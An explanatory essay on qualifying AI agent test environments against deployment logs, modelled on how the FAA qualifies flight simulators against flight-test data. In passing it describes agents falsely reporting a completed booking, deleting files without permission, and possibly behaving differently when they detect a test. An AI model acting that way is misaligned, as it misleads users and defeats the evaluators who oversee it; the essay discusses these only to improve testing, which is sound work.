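# Qualifying an AI test environment against recorded real-world behaviour, as flight simulators are qualified against flight-test data

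## Why simulators are qualified, and what the same would mean for AI tests

A flight simulator is a replica of an aircraft's cockpit that runs on a computer model of how the aircraft flies. Airlines train and examine pilots in simulators, and aviation regulators count much of that time as if it were spent in the air. Before regulators allow this, they *qualify* the simulator, which means they formally find that it matches the real aircraft closely enough for stated uses. They base this finding largely on flight-test data. Engineers record how the aircraft responds in flight tests, give the simulator the same inputs, and check that its responses match the aircraft's within published limits.

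Developers of AI agents also test their systems in artificial environments before releasing them to customers, and they have logs from systems already in use. It is still an open question whether those logs can be used to qualify an AI test environment, as flight-test recordings are used to qualify a simulator. Most of the relevant measurements date from 2026.

### What simulator time replaces

US airlines have received credit for simulator time since 1954, when federal regulators let them perform all but four manoeuvres of the pilot proficiency check in a simulator. By the end of 1973, simulators with a visual display had cut training in the aircraft for an airline pilot's certificate to about an hour and a half, which was still needed because simulators could not yet teach a pilot to land the aeroplane or get used to its feel. In 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by then the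 regulator, issued *Advanced Simulation*, the rule whose preamble gives this history. In the rule's last phase, an airline could move everything into the simulator except instruction on the parked aeroplane, experience on scheduled flights, and the "line check", an examination on a normal route. The current text, the FAA's *Appendix H to Part 121*, keeps nearly the same exceptions for simulators at the two highest of four levels, so a pilot's first take-off in the real aeroplane can be on a scheduled flight.

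The arguments for the 1980 rule included cost and safety. The FAA estimated that full adoption would save over 73 million gallons of fuel a year. US airlines had had 67 accidents during training flights since 1962, six of them fatal. Some lessons, such as how to handle wind shear or a tyre that bursts on landing, are also impossible or unsafe to give in a real aircraft.

All of this depends on the simulator behaving like the aircraft. If its nose comes up too easily before touchdown, the pilot learns a habit that fails on a real runway, and the course may have no aircraft hours left to correct it. In 1980 a commenter objected that fixed requirements would stifle new technology. The FAA replied that it would set minimum requirements, chosen because inspectors could measure them objectively, before it let simulator training replace training in the aeroplane. In the preamble to a 2006 rule,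 the FAA described the amount of training and testing permitted in a simulator as directly proportional to the simulator's qualification level, up to 100% of what the agency requires.

That rule, which appears in amended form in the FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), requires two kinds of evidence. The data package must include the manufacturer's flight-test data, and the Qualification Test Guide presents the simulator's results so that they can be judged against set tolerances. Separately, a qualified pilot must fly every listed task in the simulator and confirm that it performs and handles like the aircraft.

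### Agents, test environments and logs

An AI *agent* is a language model that works towards a given goal in a loop. It calls a tool (such as a search, a database query or a command on a computer), reads the result and decides what to do next. To do this, the model needs a *harness*, the software that supplies its standing instructions, passes on its tool calls, returns the results and keeps its memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "evaluating an agent" to mean evaluating the harness and model together.

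A *test environment*, or sandbox, is everything an agent encounters during an evaluation, including instructions, tools, files, network and users. Some of it may be real and some invented. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes one that the digital bank Nubank uses to screen customer-service agents before they talk to customers. The agent sees the live descriptions of the bank's tools and decides which to call and in what order, but tools that would read or change stored records return made-up responses in the correct format. A batch of 100 test conversations takes under ten minutes. Most of the engineering effort went into integration, and engineers had to continually realign the tool descriptions, sample data, authentication and simulated customer profiles with the live service.

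A *deployment log* is the stored record of what users, model and tools did in real use. The fullest logs contain every message, tool call and result, but even these may omit the outcome, which matters most. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a session from its outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the reservations database contains no booking, and someone who has only the conversation cannot tell that the booking is missing.

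Developers rely on tests for much the same reasons that airlines rely on simulators. According to Anthropic, a team without tests waits for complaints, fixes the fault by hand and hopes that nothing else broke. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that a laboratory has to know how a model is likely to behave in real use as well as what it can do. Trying the new model on live systems is a poor way to find out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind OpenAI's summary, points out that the harms the developer wants to forecast, such as leaked data or damaging changes, could then happen during the test. Aviation had the same problem, as the 67 training accidents showed.

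An unrepresentative test environment can badly mislead a developer. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates for tool calls when users write in different languages. In English, Qwen3-Next-80B made errors in 5.5% of cases and GPT-5 in 13.5%. In Chinese, the rates were 46.5% and 28.5%. The models had often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but filled in its fields in the user's language where the software expected English. A company that had Chinese-speaking customers but tested with English-speaking simulated users would have seen no sign of this problem and chosen Qwen3-Next-80B, the worse model for its customers.

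### The environment is the thing to qualify

In the aviation comparison, the agent corresponds to the pilot and the test environment to the simulated aircraft. These roles are easy to reverse because discussions of certifying or approving AI are nearly always about the model.

| In aviation | In AI testing |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Agent (model and harness) |
| Aircraft in flight | Production: real tools, files, network and users |
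| Simulator | Test environment |
| Movements of the controls | Tool calls and messages from the agent |
| Response of the aircraft | Tool results and replies from users |
| Flight-test recordings | Deployment logs |
| Pilot's examination in the simulator | Evaluation of the agent |

An evaluation score belongs in the last row because it describes the agent and assumes that the environment is sound. Qualification tests that assumption. An agent's 95% pass rate is not evidence about whether the tests resemble its future work, just as a pilot's failure in a simulator examination is not evidence about whether the simulator flies correctly. AI testing is most like the use of simulators to examine pilots, but simulators are also used to train them. *Progress in the Development of Unified Fidelity Metrics for Rotorcraft Flight Simulators*, by White, Perfect and colleagues, therefore gives qualification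 two purposes: to show that a student can learn to fly safely on the device, and to show that the device replicates the aircraft and its surroundings. Only the second purpose matters for an environment used only to measure agents.

Liu and colleagues draw the line between agent and environment in the same place, using vocabulary from robotics. They call whatever the environment does after the agent calls a tool the *transition*. In idealised environments, tool calls return at once and always succeed, whereas real services time out or return half a response. They devote much of their programme to training and testing the agent under deliberately varied conditions so that it can cope with this mismatch, while qualification measures the mismatch and leaves the agent unchanged.

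The harness is hard to classify because the model interacts with the world only through it, but it belongs with the model, since the two together make up the agent. If the evaluator runs the model in a different harness from the one used in production, with different standing instructions or fewer tools, it is like changing the pilot, and the evaluator learns little about the simulator from the comparison. The evaluator therefore has to name the harness in the qualification and hold it fixed.

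### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

There are two ways to compare an environment with reality, and they catch different faults.

An *open-loop test* feeds recorded inputs into the simulator and compares its responses with the recorded ones. In aviation the inputs are the control movements from a flight test. For an AI sandbox they could be shell commands, the text instructions a coding agent uses to operate a computer. Suppose that in production an agent listed the files in a project, ran its automatic tests, and uploaded its changes to a shared server. The evaluator restores the project to its state before the session, enters the same three commands in the sandbox and compares the outputs. The file lists are identical. The test run shows the same two failures but takes four seconds longer, which should not count as a mismatch. The upload worked in production but fails in the sandbox, which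 has no network connection. The evaluator now knows exactly which component is wrong, without having run a model. However, the test doesn't show how the sandbox would have responded to a command that the logged agent never typed.

In a *closed-loop test*, the pilot or agent acts freely in the simulator, and the evaluator compares the resulting behaviour with behaviour in reality. Suppose an agent in production deleted files without permission in 20 of every 10,000 sessions. The developer puts the identical model and harness into the sandbox with the tasks from those sessions and lets the agent choose its own commands. It deletes files without permission in 60 of 10,000 sessions. Because the agent and tasks are the same, the threefold difference comes from the environment or from chance, and chance is unlikely to produce a difference this large with these counts. The sandbox's missing network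 could well be the cause, if an agent that cannot upload its work responds by deleting files. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misaligned behaviour. They also ran a comparison of this type, in which GPT-5.4 answered again from the opening parts of its own logged conversations, and they call the difference from production "environment fidelity error".

A closed-loop test bears directly on the number a developer wants to trust, but it is a blunt instrument for finding faults. Two defects can push a rate in opposite directions and cancel out. The result also belongs to one agent. Liu and colleagues write the gap between simulation and reality as

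G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π),

where π is the agent's way of choosing actions and ψ is some measure of its performance, taken once in simulation (s) and once in reality (r). The π on the left-hand side matters here. A sandbox with a broken email tool has no gap at all for an agent that never sends email. Yet the agent a developer most wants to test is the next one, which has no production record, and it may be the first to try the email tool.

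Aviation is stronger on open-loop testing. When White and colleagues wrote, around 2010, regulators had numerical criteria for the components of a helicopter simulator, but White and colleagues knew of no quantitative method in use for judging the whole system with a pilot performing a task. The pilot's opinion filled that place. Later research at the University of Liverpool set out to replace opinion with measurement, on the premise that a simulator is good if the pilot's control strategy for a task is equivalent in flight and in simulation. (Part 60 uses "closed loop testing" more narrowly, for a method in which automatic controllers steer the simulator along a response fixed in advance. Here the term always means a pilot or agent who is free to act.)

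AI developers ought to find the closed-loop test easier. They can run an exact copy of the deployed agent ten thousand times, with no memory or fatigue carrying over between runs. But the copy may detect that it is in a test and behave differently as a result.

### Where the two cases differ

Chance affects AI tests much more than flight simulator tests. A simulator that starts from the same state and receives the same control movements should respond the same way each time, and an aircraft in calm air nearly does. AI agents and human users both vary from run to run. Anthropic warns that an agent may succeed at one task 90% of the time and at another 50%, so it can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. One logged session and one simulated session can therefore differ even when nothing is wrong with the environment, or match even when the environment is faulty.

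Unlike deployment logs, flight-test recordings also come from designed experiments. A test pilot flies a chosen manoeuvre at a chosen weight, height and speed, with instruments fitted for the purpose. Under Part 60, the FAA accepts flight-test data from someone other than the manufacturer only if that source followed flight-test methods, including a written plan. Deployment logs record unplanned sessions in which users asked for what they wanted that day, files and services were in whatever state they happened to be in, and the software stored what its programmers had thought worth storing.

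Aircraft and AI agents also differ in the range of conditions they face. An aircraft flies within known limits of speed, height, weight and angle, and the pilot who vouches for a simulator under Part 60 does so for the "normal operating envelope". Within that envelope, the laws of motion connect one tested point to the next, so engineers have grounds to trust the simulator at points where nobody flew a test. The tasks people bring to an agent have no such limits, and they change over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, new third-party tools, world events and the seasons among the things that change what users ask. Developers also have no equivalent of the laws of motion, so they can't work out from a sandbox's faithful reproduction of refund requests how well it will handle a request to migrate a database.

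## How a flight simulator is compared with flight-test data

In the United States, the owner or operator of a simulator, often an airline or a flight school, has to prove that the simulator matches the aircraft. Part 60 calls this party the *sponsor*. The sponsor runs the tests and compiles the results in the Qualification Test Guide (QTG). The FAA reviews the guide, witnesses tests and has one of its own pilots fly the simulator.

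The FAA could hardly do all the testing itself. Its simulator programme had 25 staff at the end of 2025 and oversaw 1,181 devices, according to *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. About 73% of the devices were full-flight simulators, which replicate a specific aircraft and have a motion system and a view out of the flight deck. The rest were simpler devices, which sponsors use mainly to introduce pilots to procedures.

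Appendix A to Part 60, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, sets the standards for full-flight simulators of aeroplanes. Much of the required evidence comes from *objective tests*, which compare measured quantities with a recording from the aircraft. The normal take-off test is a convenient example to follow from start to finish because it is simple and every such simulator has to pass it.

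### What the flight test has to record

An objective test needs a flight that engineers can repeat in the simulator. For each manoeuvre, Appendix A therefore requires the flight-test plan to give the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the starting conditions, and the aeroplane's configuration (such as flap position), weight and centre of gravity (the point where it balances). The plan must also give anything else engineers would need to recreate the conditions. If nobody noted a steady headwind of 5 knots, for example, the simulator would show about 5 knots too little airspeed throughout the take-off run and fail a test that allows an error of only 3 knots.

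The flight-test data must reach the FAA without "alteration, adjustments, or bias". A supplier may correct a known calibration error in an instrument if the QTG explains how. The recording must also have enough resolution for an inspector to tell whether the simulator is within tolerance. The FAA recommends that new suppliers discuss their flight-test plan with it before the flight, though it does not require anyone to submit the plan in advance. It has rejected data from inexperienced suppliers, who often sent irrelevant or mislabelled recordings or gave too little information about the initial conditions.

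Airliners also carry recorders on ordinary flights, and these recordings are aviation's closest equivalent to deployment logs. The FAA decides case by case whether to accept them, and it accepts them only as a supplement to flight-test data.

The current text of Part 60, the eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006), lets the FAA accept predictions, engineering simulations and figures from pilots' manuals for particular applications, in addition to the manufacturer's flight-test data. If the data package still doesn't support the qualification, the FAA can require more flight testing.

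The FAA is also cautious about applying data from one version of an aeroplane to another. Manufacturers collect most of their validation data with one "baseline" engine. If an airline flies the same aeroplane with the same type of engine, but at a thrust rating 5% above any already validated in flight, the QTG must normally include new flight-test data for selected manoeuvres, the normal take-off among them. The sponsor can avoid this if flight tests have already confirmed that the extra thrust does not change how the aeroplane flies.

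### The take-off test, step by step

A table in Appendix A lists the tests and their tolerances. The FAA printed a corrected version in May 2016 in *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather*. The normal take-off test, 1.b.4, needs data from two take-offs, one near the maximum permitted weight with the centre of gravity in the middle of its range, and one at a light weight with the centre of gravity towards the tail. If the aeroplane has more than one approved flap setting for take-off, the two flights must use different settings. Each recording runs from when the pilot releases the brakes until the aeroplane is at least 61 metres (200 feet) above the ground.

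An engineer puts the simulator on a simulated runway and gives it the weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, temperature and wind from the flight. A *driver program* then releases the brakes and feeds in the recorded control movements at the recorded times, and the simulator's mathematical model calculates how the aeroplane responds. This is an open-loop test. The QTG has to list every quantity that the driver program drives or constrains during the run. Readers need this list because a quantity that the program holds to its recorded value will match however bad the model is.

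The output is a set of *time histories*, graphs of one quantity against time. The sponsor presents the simulator's results so that an inspector can easily compare them with the flight data, for instance by laying one curve over the other. Reference points must show how the two line up in time, and the simulator's curve must not hide the aircraft's. The graphs come with the initial conditions, the instructions for running the test, the date, a copy of the validation data, and the document and page the data came from.

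The simulator must stay within 3 knots of the recorded airspeed and 6 metres of the recorded height. It must also stay within 1.5 degrees of the recorded pitch angle (how far the nose points above the horizon) and angle of attack (the angle at which the aeroplane meets the oncoming air). If the aeroplane has "reversible" controls, where the air pressing on the control surfaces pushes back against the pilot's hands, the force on the control column must also match within 5 pounds or 10%.

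The values in the following table are invented. Each cell gives the aircraft first and the simulator second.

| Time after brake release | Airspeed (knots) | Pitch angle | Angle of attack | Height (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s, on the runway | 95 / 96 | 0.0° / 0.0° | 0.0° / 0.0° | 0 / 0 |
| 33 s, nose rising | 146 / 147 | 6.0° / 6.8° | 6.0° / 6.8° | 0 / 0 |
| 37 s, just airborne | 154 / 153 | 12.0° / 14.1° | 8.0° / 9.2° | 8 / 9 |
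| 43 s, climbing | 158 / 156 | 14.5° / 15.1° | 6.5° / 6.9° | 61 / 66 |
| Largest difference | 2 | 2.1° | 1.2° | 5 |
| Tolerance | 3 | 1.5° | 1.5° | 6 |
| Result | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |

A real comparison covers the whole of each curve, but four moments are enough to show the fault. Just after lift-off the simulator's nose is 2.1 degrees too high, and good matches at the other three moments do not make up for that. Appendix A leaves some room for engineering judgement, because a test fails when its results "clearly fall outside" the tolerance. An inspector might accept a momentary spike of 1.6 degrees, but would be less likely to accept a difference of 2.1 degrees that builds up over several seconds.

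The other columns help to find the cause. At 33 seconds the simulator's nose is already 0.8 degrees too high although the airspeed is nearly right, so the same movement of the controls is lifting the nose too fast. The model may give the elevator (the control surface that raises and lowers the nose) too much power, or somebody may have set the centre of gravity too far back. Wrong engine thrust is unlikely, because it would have made the two airspeeds drift apart along the runway.

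If a problem like this turns up during the FAA's evaluation, the evaluation team may repeat the test or have the QTG amended. The FAA can also grant a lower qualification level than the sponsor requested if the results support it. That wouldn't help here, because test 1.b.4 applies with the same tolerances at all four levels.

### Tolerances for other manoeuvres

The same 2016 FAA table covers taxiing, climbing, cruising, stopping, engine response, the feel of the controls and more. The selection below shows how the form of the tolerance changes with the manoeuvre.

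| Test | Quantity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal climb | Airspeed | 3 knots |
| | Rate of climb | 0.5 m/s or 5% |
| Normal landing | Airspeed, pitch angle, angle of attack | 3 knots, 1.5°, 1.5° |
| | Height | 3 m or 10% |
| Braking on a dry runway, stops of up to 1,220 m | Time | 1.5 s or 5% |
| | Distance | The smaller of 61 m and 10% |
| Short-period oscillation | Pitch angle or pitch rate | 1.5° or 2° per second |
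| | Up-and-down acceleration | 0.1 g |
| Phugoid | Period | 10% |
| | Damping | 10% of the time to halve or double, or 0.02 of damping ratio |

The last two tests concern motions that an aeroplane makes by itself after something disturbs it. The short-period oscillation is a quick nodding of the nose. The *phugoid* is a slow oscillation in which the aeroplane repeatedly sinks and speeds up, then rises and slows down. For the phugoid, the FAA compares the period, which is the time one full cycle takes, and the damping, which is how quickly the swings die away, instead of comparing the curves point by point.

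Comparing the two curves point by point would be misleading. If one cycle of the phugoid takes 60 seconds in the aircraft and 63 in the simulator, the simulator is well within the 10% tolerance. But after three cycles it is 9 seconds behind, and the curves are visibly out of phase.

The *damping ratio*, ζ, is zero for an oscillation that never dies away and grows as the oscillation dies away faster. For light damping, the time in which the swings shrink by half is approximately

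t½ ≈ 0.11 × T / ζ,

where T is the period. Take an invented aircraft with a period of 60 seconds and a damping ratio of 0.04. Its phugoid halves in about 165 seconds. A tolerance of 10% on that time would allow anything from 149 to 182 seconds. The alternative, 0.02 either way on the damping ratio, allows ratios from 0.02 to 0.06, which at the same period means anything from 110 to 331 seconds.

Where the FAA gives two tolerances for one quantity, the less restrictive generally applies, so the sponsor may use the wider range. A simulator could therefore pass even if its phugoid takes twice as long to fade as the aircraft's. This leniency has some justification, because the damping is so weak that an error of 0.01 in measuring the aircraft's damping ratio changes the halving time by 20% to 33%.

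On landing, the simulator's height must match the aircraft's to within 10% or 3 metres, whichever is larger. The recording starts at least 61 metres up, where 10% is about 6 metres. Below 30 metres, 10% is less than 3 metres, so the fixed allowance applies. Without it, the simulator would have to match the aircraft to within centimetres just before touchdown. The FAA sometimes reverses this general rule and applies the smaller tolerance, as it does for braking. If the real aircraft took 900 metres to stop, the simulator's stopping distance must be within 61 metres of that, rather than within 90 metres (10%).

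The FAA allows tolerances because mathematical modelling and the collection of reference data are "often inexact". Some of the permitted difference therefore accounts for errors in recording the real aircraft. When the reference data come from an engineering simulation that uses the same models as the simulator, the FAA generally allows only 40% of the tolerance it allows for flight-test data.

### Rules against a hollow pass

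A simulator could meet every tolerance in the table and still fly badly in all other conditions. If the engineers in the take-off example could not find out why the nose comes up too fast, they could add a correction that takes effect only at the two weights and flap settings in the test. The simulator would then pass, but its nose would still come up too fast in a take-off at a medium weight. Appendix A forbids programming a simulator so that its model is correct only at the test points. An AI sandbox would have the same defect if it replied accurately to the commands in its validation logs but poorly to all others.

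Appendix A also limits the use of judgement. Flight data can fluctuate, and an engineer may have to interpolate or choose a best fit, but that judgement must not rest on a single quantity. The sponsor has to supply all the relevant quantities. Where the simulator's curve cannot match the flight data throughout, the sponsor has to justify the difference by comparing related variables. A sponsor who blamed the failed pitch angle on a noisy recording would have to show that the angle of attack, height and elevator position were consistent with that explanation.

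Two curves can also agree for the wrong reason, for instance if the simulator flew at a different speed from the aircraft. For the short-period oscillation, the sponsor may use up-and-down acceleration to establish the match, but must also show the airspeed, altitude, control input and configuration. Tests must normally use weights and centres of gravity typical of everyday operation.

Flight-control computers in modern aeroplanes continually correct the aeroplane's motion, and in a simulator the same corrections can hide errors in the airframe model. Sponsors of simulators for highly automated aeroplanes must therefore test handling both with the computers' help and with that help switched off or degraded. They run the phugoid test, for example, in a "non-normal" control mode.

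The FAA requires a driver program for simulators at Levels C and D, the two highest, and encourages one for the others. The program enters the same inputs at the same moments every time, which no human pilot can do. It must still be possible to run every test by hand, and the QTG must give detailed steps for doing so. Appendix A doesn't explain this requirement, but one clear benefit is that manual tests include the column, pedals and levers a trainee uses, which a driver program can bypass by passing its inputs straight to the software.

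Finally, the sponsor may test each subsystem separately but must also test the complete simulator. Delays, for example, can add up across subsystems. A control movement passes through several computers before the motion platform, the instruments and the outside view respond. Each computer may add only a few thousandths of a second, but the total could change how the aeroplane feels to fly, so engineers measure the delay across the whole chain. If the sponsor runs the tests at the manufacturer's factory, it must repeat at least a third of them where the training will take place.

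### What pilots have to judge

Objective tests cover only a sample of a simulator's behaviour, and some of what matters to a pilot is hard to graph. Qualification therefore also includes *subjective tests*, in which pilots fly the simulator and judge it.

The sponsor chooses a pilot qualified on the aircraft to fly the tasks listed for the desired level and vouch for the simulator's performance and handling. The pilot, or another suitably trained person, also checks that the simulated systems work like the real ones and that the cockpit is laid out correctly. Under the eCFR text, a named employee of the sponsor then signs a statement confirming all this and noting any exceptions. If the aircraft is too new to have a type certificate, or the sponsor has not operated it before, the sponsor may instead choose a pilot qualified on an aeroplane of similar size and configuration.

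The tasks follow a flight from the checks before engine start to parking. They include steep turns, approaches to a stall, an engine failure during take-off, instrument approaches, a rapid loss of cabin pressure and an emergency evacuation. The FAA lists further subjective tests for airport scenery, motion effects, sound, special effects and the instructor's controls.

The sponsor chooses the pilot, which is an obvious weakness. The FAA's own pilot also assesses the simulator as a check, although Appendix A does not require the evaluation to include every task for which the simulator will qualify. A pilot's judgement is also an opinion with no tolerance, the same gap that White and colleagues described for helicopter simulators.

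Unlike the time histories, however, the subjective tests are closed-loop, with the pilot reacting to the simulator's responses. A pilot who flies at ordinary weights and speeds also spends most of the time between the test points, where errors would show in a model corrected only at those points.

### Levels A to D and the resulting documents

The four levels differ in the tasks a simulator may support and in the number of tests it must pass. These are some of the differences:

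| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal take-offs and landings | No | Recurrent training only | Yes | Yes |
| Full stalls, if the sponsor seeks this | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test of Dutch roll (a combined swaying and rolling) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test of how the controls move after release | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Driver program | Encouraged | Encouraged | Required | Required |

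The tests a simulator must pass do not exactly match the training tasks it can qualify for. For example, a Level A simulator must pass the normal take-off test although it cannot qualify for normal take-offs as a training task. The difference between Levels C and D is relatively narrow. In Appendix A's example, a simulator that fails the Level D tolerances for sound qualifies at Level C instead.

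When a simulator passes, the FAA issues a *Statement of Qualification*. The statement names the sponsor, the aircraft and its configuration, including details such as the engine model, and gives the level and tasks for which the simulator qualifies. It also lists exclusions, such as circling approaches or wind shear training if the sponsor did not seek qualification for them. A separate FAA authority must still approve the simulator's use in a particular training programme before anyone can train in it.

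The sponsor then adds the results of the FAA-witnessed tests to the QTG, which becomes the *Master Qualification Test Guide*. A copy stays with the simulator. For any simulator that first qualified after May 2014, the master guide must be electronic and contain the original validation data, as digital files or as scans of the original graphs. Inspectors can therefore check the aircraft's recorded data years later instead of relying on the sponsor's summary. The master guide is also the baseline for the yearly tests.

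### US, European and international standards in 2026

The US procedure has changed little since the FAA corrected its table in 2016. In the current eCFR text, Appendix A still uses a table with the same number for its tests and tolerances. Later amendments include a 2024 reference to extra requirements for "powered-lift" aircraft, which can take off vertically and then fly on wings. Decisions are now made by the "responsible Flight Standards office", whereas the 2016 table refers sponsors to the manager of the simulator programme. GAO reports industry concerns that parts of the standards are over 20 years old and haven't kept up with technology such as virtual reality.

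The international standard is the *Manual of Criteria for the Qualification of Flight Simulation Training Devices* (fourth edition, 2015), usually called Doc 9625, from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. It is guidance that national regulators may adopt. According to the bookseller standart.aero, the volume on aeroplanes defines seven standard kinds of device and also lets users work out the features they need from a list of training tasks.

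Regulators have adopted the manual unevenly. *International Harmonization of Flight Simulation Training Device (FSTD) Standards Using Consensus Standards* (2025), a paper the United States submitted to ICAO's assembly, describes the problem. Regulators used to keep their simulator standards in guidance documents, which they could revise easily, but several have since turned them into regulations, which take years to amend. The manual's device types also often don't match the levels in national rules, so a simulator that fits one scheme may have no exact equivalent in another.

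European regulators are moving closer to the manual, but for now they still use fixed types and levels. The aeroplane standard in force is CS-FSTD(A) Issue 2, according to AFM's *EASA introduces capability-based FSTD qualification framework in 2026* (2026). A new system will replace it on 30 April 2028 under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/781* (2026). Regulators will then rate each of 14 simulator features, including ground handling, sound, motion and the outside view, as specific to the aircraft, representative of it, generic or absent.

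The regulation includes a conversion table for simulators qualified under the old European levels. Level D corresponds to "specific" on all 14 features. Level C is the same except for sound, vibration and the outside view, where "representative" is enough.

The European and US systems share the basic method. The European regulation defines a QTG as a document that demonstrates compliance with prescribed tolerances, and a pilot must also make a "fly-out", a simulated flight during the subjective tests. Under this regulation, validation data can come from ground and flight tests, engineering data and "other applicable sources". The US rule, Part 60, also accepts several of these sources, but requires the validation data package to include the manufacturer's flight-test data.

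The larger difference is in how regulators will use the result. A US simulator has one letter, which largely determines the tasks it can support. EASA's *Flight Simulation Training Devices (FSTD)*, a guide from the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes an optional "task-to-tool" method for courses on a specific aircraft type and for recurrent training. A training organisation first works out which features a task needs and how faithful each must be, then chooses a device that meets those requirements. A simulator with generic sound could therefore be good enough for one exercise but not for another.

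## What a passed flight-simulator test leaves unproven

A qualified simulator responds to anything a trainee does, including things no test pilot has tried in the aircraft. How much to trust those untested responses depends on what engineers based them on.

### The validation envelope

Engineers fit equations to the flight recordings instead of replaying them. The equations describe the forces on the aeroplane and contain unknown coefficients, such as how much lift the wing gains for each extra degree of angle of attack. Engineers adjust the coefficients until the calculated motion fits the recorded motion. The National Academies' *Validation of Aircraft Flight Simulators* describes this technique, *parameter identification*, as routine.

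The FAA's validated region includes any part of the aerodynamic model that engineers have made to conform to flight-test results. It extends beyond the tests in the QTG because such a model also covers conditions between the tested ones.

The *validation envelope* is the range of conditions for which validation data support the simulator. For training in recovery from extreme attitudes, the FAA distinguishes three regions:

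| Region | Basis of the model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test validated | Comparison with flight-test data | High |
| Wind tunnel or analytical | Wind-tunnel tests or other reliable predictions, with no comparison with flight | Moderate |
| Extrapolated | A "best guess", such as continuing a trend in a straight line or holding the last known value | Low |

A chart can show these regions by plotting angle of attack against sideslip, which is the angle at which the air meets the aeroplane from the left or right of its nose. These two angles largely determine the aerodynamic forces. Bank angle matters much less, because an aeroplane can fly on its side with the air still meeting it head-on.

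Suppose flight tests covered sideslip up to 10 degrees and wind-tunnel tests up to 20, and the programmers used the 20-degree value for all larger angles. At 28 degrees, the simulated tail fin produces the same sideways force as at 20. The real fin might produce more, or stall and produce much less. The trainee feels a smooth, plausible response and can't tell that it is a guess.

The FAA now requires a display that shows the instructor how faithful the simulator is likely to be throughout an upset exercise. Upset training should stay in the regions where confidence in the simulator's fidelity is high or moderate, although the FAA tolerates brief departures from them. It is hard to say what the axes of a similar chart would be for the tasks people give to AI agents.

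### Reference data from another simulator

The FAA accepts substitutes for flight tests that are too dangerous or expensive. Its *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) lets test pilots simulate an engine failure after take-off at a safe altitude instead of just above the runway. Engineers may also calculate the stopping distance on ice from the distance measured on a dry runway, adjusting for the lower friction.

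A manufacturer that modifies an aeroplane may also be able to supply reference data from its own engineering simulator. The original simulation must be fully validated against flight tests, and the modification must be incremental. The manufacturer must let the FAA audit the simulation and show that its methods have predicted flight-test results before. The engineering simulator needs a flight deck and controls for manual flight, and it must run the same models that the manufacturer releases for training simulators.

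The training simulator's tolerance is then generally only 40% of the flight-test tolerance. For a normal take-off, it must match airspeed to within 1.2 knots instead of 3, pitch to within 0.6 degrees and height to within 2.4 metres.

A training simulator has to match the manufacturer's simulator more closely than it has to match a real flight, even though the manufacturer's simulator is weaker evidence. A flight-test tolerance has to allow for gusts, instrument errors and imperfect equations, and these sources of difference disappear when both simulators run the same equations. The FAA's *NSP Guidance on the Application of Non-Flight Test Tolerances* (2009) therefore calls for an "essential match", to confirm that the training simulator implements the manufacturer's models correctly. A discrepancy of 2.5 knots would be acceptable against a real flight, but between two simulators running the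 same model it probably indicates a mistake. Some differences are still legitimate. For example, the two computers may update their calculations at different rates, or one may use real aircraft electronics where the other uses software.

The guideline used to be 20%. A working group that the Royal Aeronautical Society assembled in 2006 recommended raising it to 40%, because ordinary differences in hardware and numerical methods could push a sound simulator past the old limit. The FAA adopted the new figure in its 2009 bulletin. Only the "essential match" is binding, and a sponsor who exceeds 40% may still pass with a good explanation in the master guide.

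This comparison cannot show that the engineering simulator is right about the modified aeroplane. If its airspeed is wrong by 3 knots and the training simulator adds 1.2 knots in the same direction, the total error is 4.2 knots, which would fail a comparison with flight-test data. Nobody has measured the engineering simulator's error, so the FAA is relying on the manufacturer's record of past predictions. An AI developer would have the same problem after checking one simulated customer against another built on the same language model, because the two might agree almost perfectly and both be unlike real customers.

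### Training pilots in full stalls

A wing stalls when its angle of attack is too large for air to flow smoothly over it, and lift falls. Airline training used to focus on recovering at the first warning of a stall, so there was little need for simulators to be accurate beyond that point.

On 12 February 2009, the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 let their speed fall on the approach to Buffalo, New York, until the stall warning shook the control column. The captain pulled back when he should have pushed forward. The aeroplane stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. In the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, Congress directed the FAA to require airlines to train pilots in recovering from stalls and upsets. Simulators therefore needed standards for these manoeuvres, which the FAA (2016) set in a rule. After 12 March 2019,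 the rule allowed sponsors to use older simulators for the new tasks only if those simulators had been evaluated and qualified for them.

The usual method of comparing curves works poorly for stalls, because the airflow is unsteady and the same control movements can make an aeroplane roll differently on two flights. The FAA therefore sets no strict tolerances beyond the angle at which the pilot gets a clear sign of the stall, such as heavy shaking or the nose dropping by itself. Stalled flight is probably the closest aviation comes to the run-to-run variation of AI agents, and the FAA dealt with it by asking for a different kind of evidence.

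That evidence includes a written statement about the model. The sponsor must identify the data sources, list the types of flight-test manoeuvre used and declare the range of angles over which the model is valid. This range must extend at least 10 degrees beyond the stall. The model must include features such as weakened controls, uncommanded rolling and "apparent randomness" where the aircraft type has them. If flight tests would be too dangerous, the data provider is expected to make a reasonable attempt with wind-tunnel data and analysis.

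The sponsor must also have an expert pilot judge the simulator. This pilot must have held a qualification on the aircraft type and flown stalls, through to recovery, in an aeroplane covered by the same qualification. If that aeroplane was a different model from the one simulated, documents such as flight-test reports must account for the differences. A sponsor who cannot find such a pilot may ask the FAA to accept another method.

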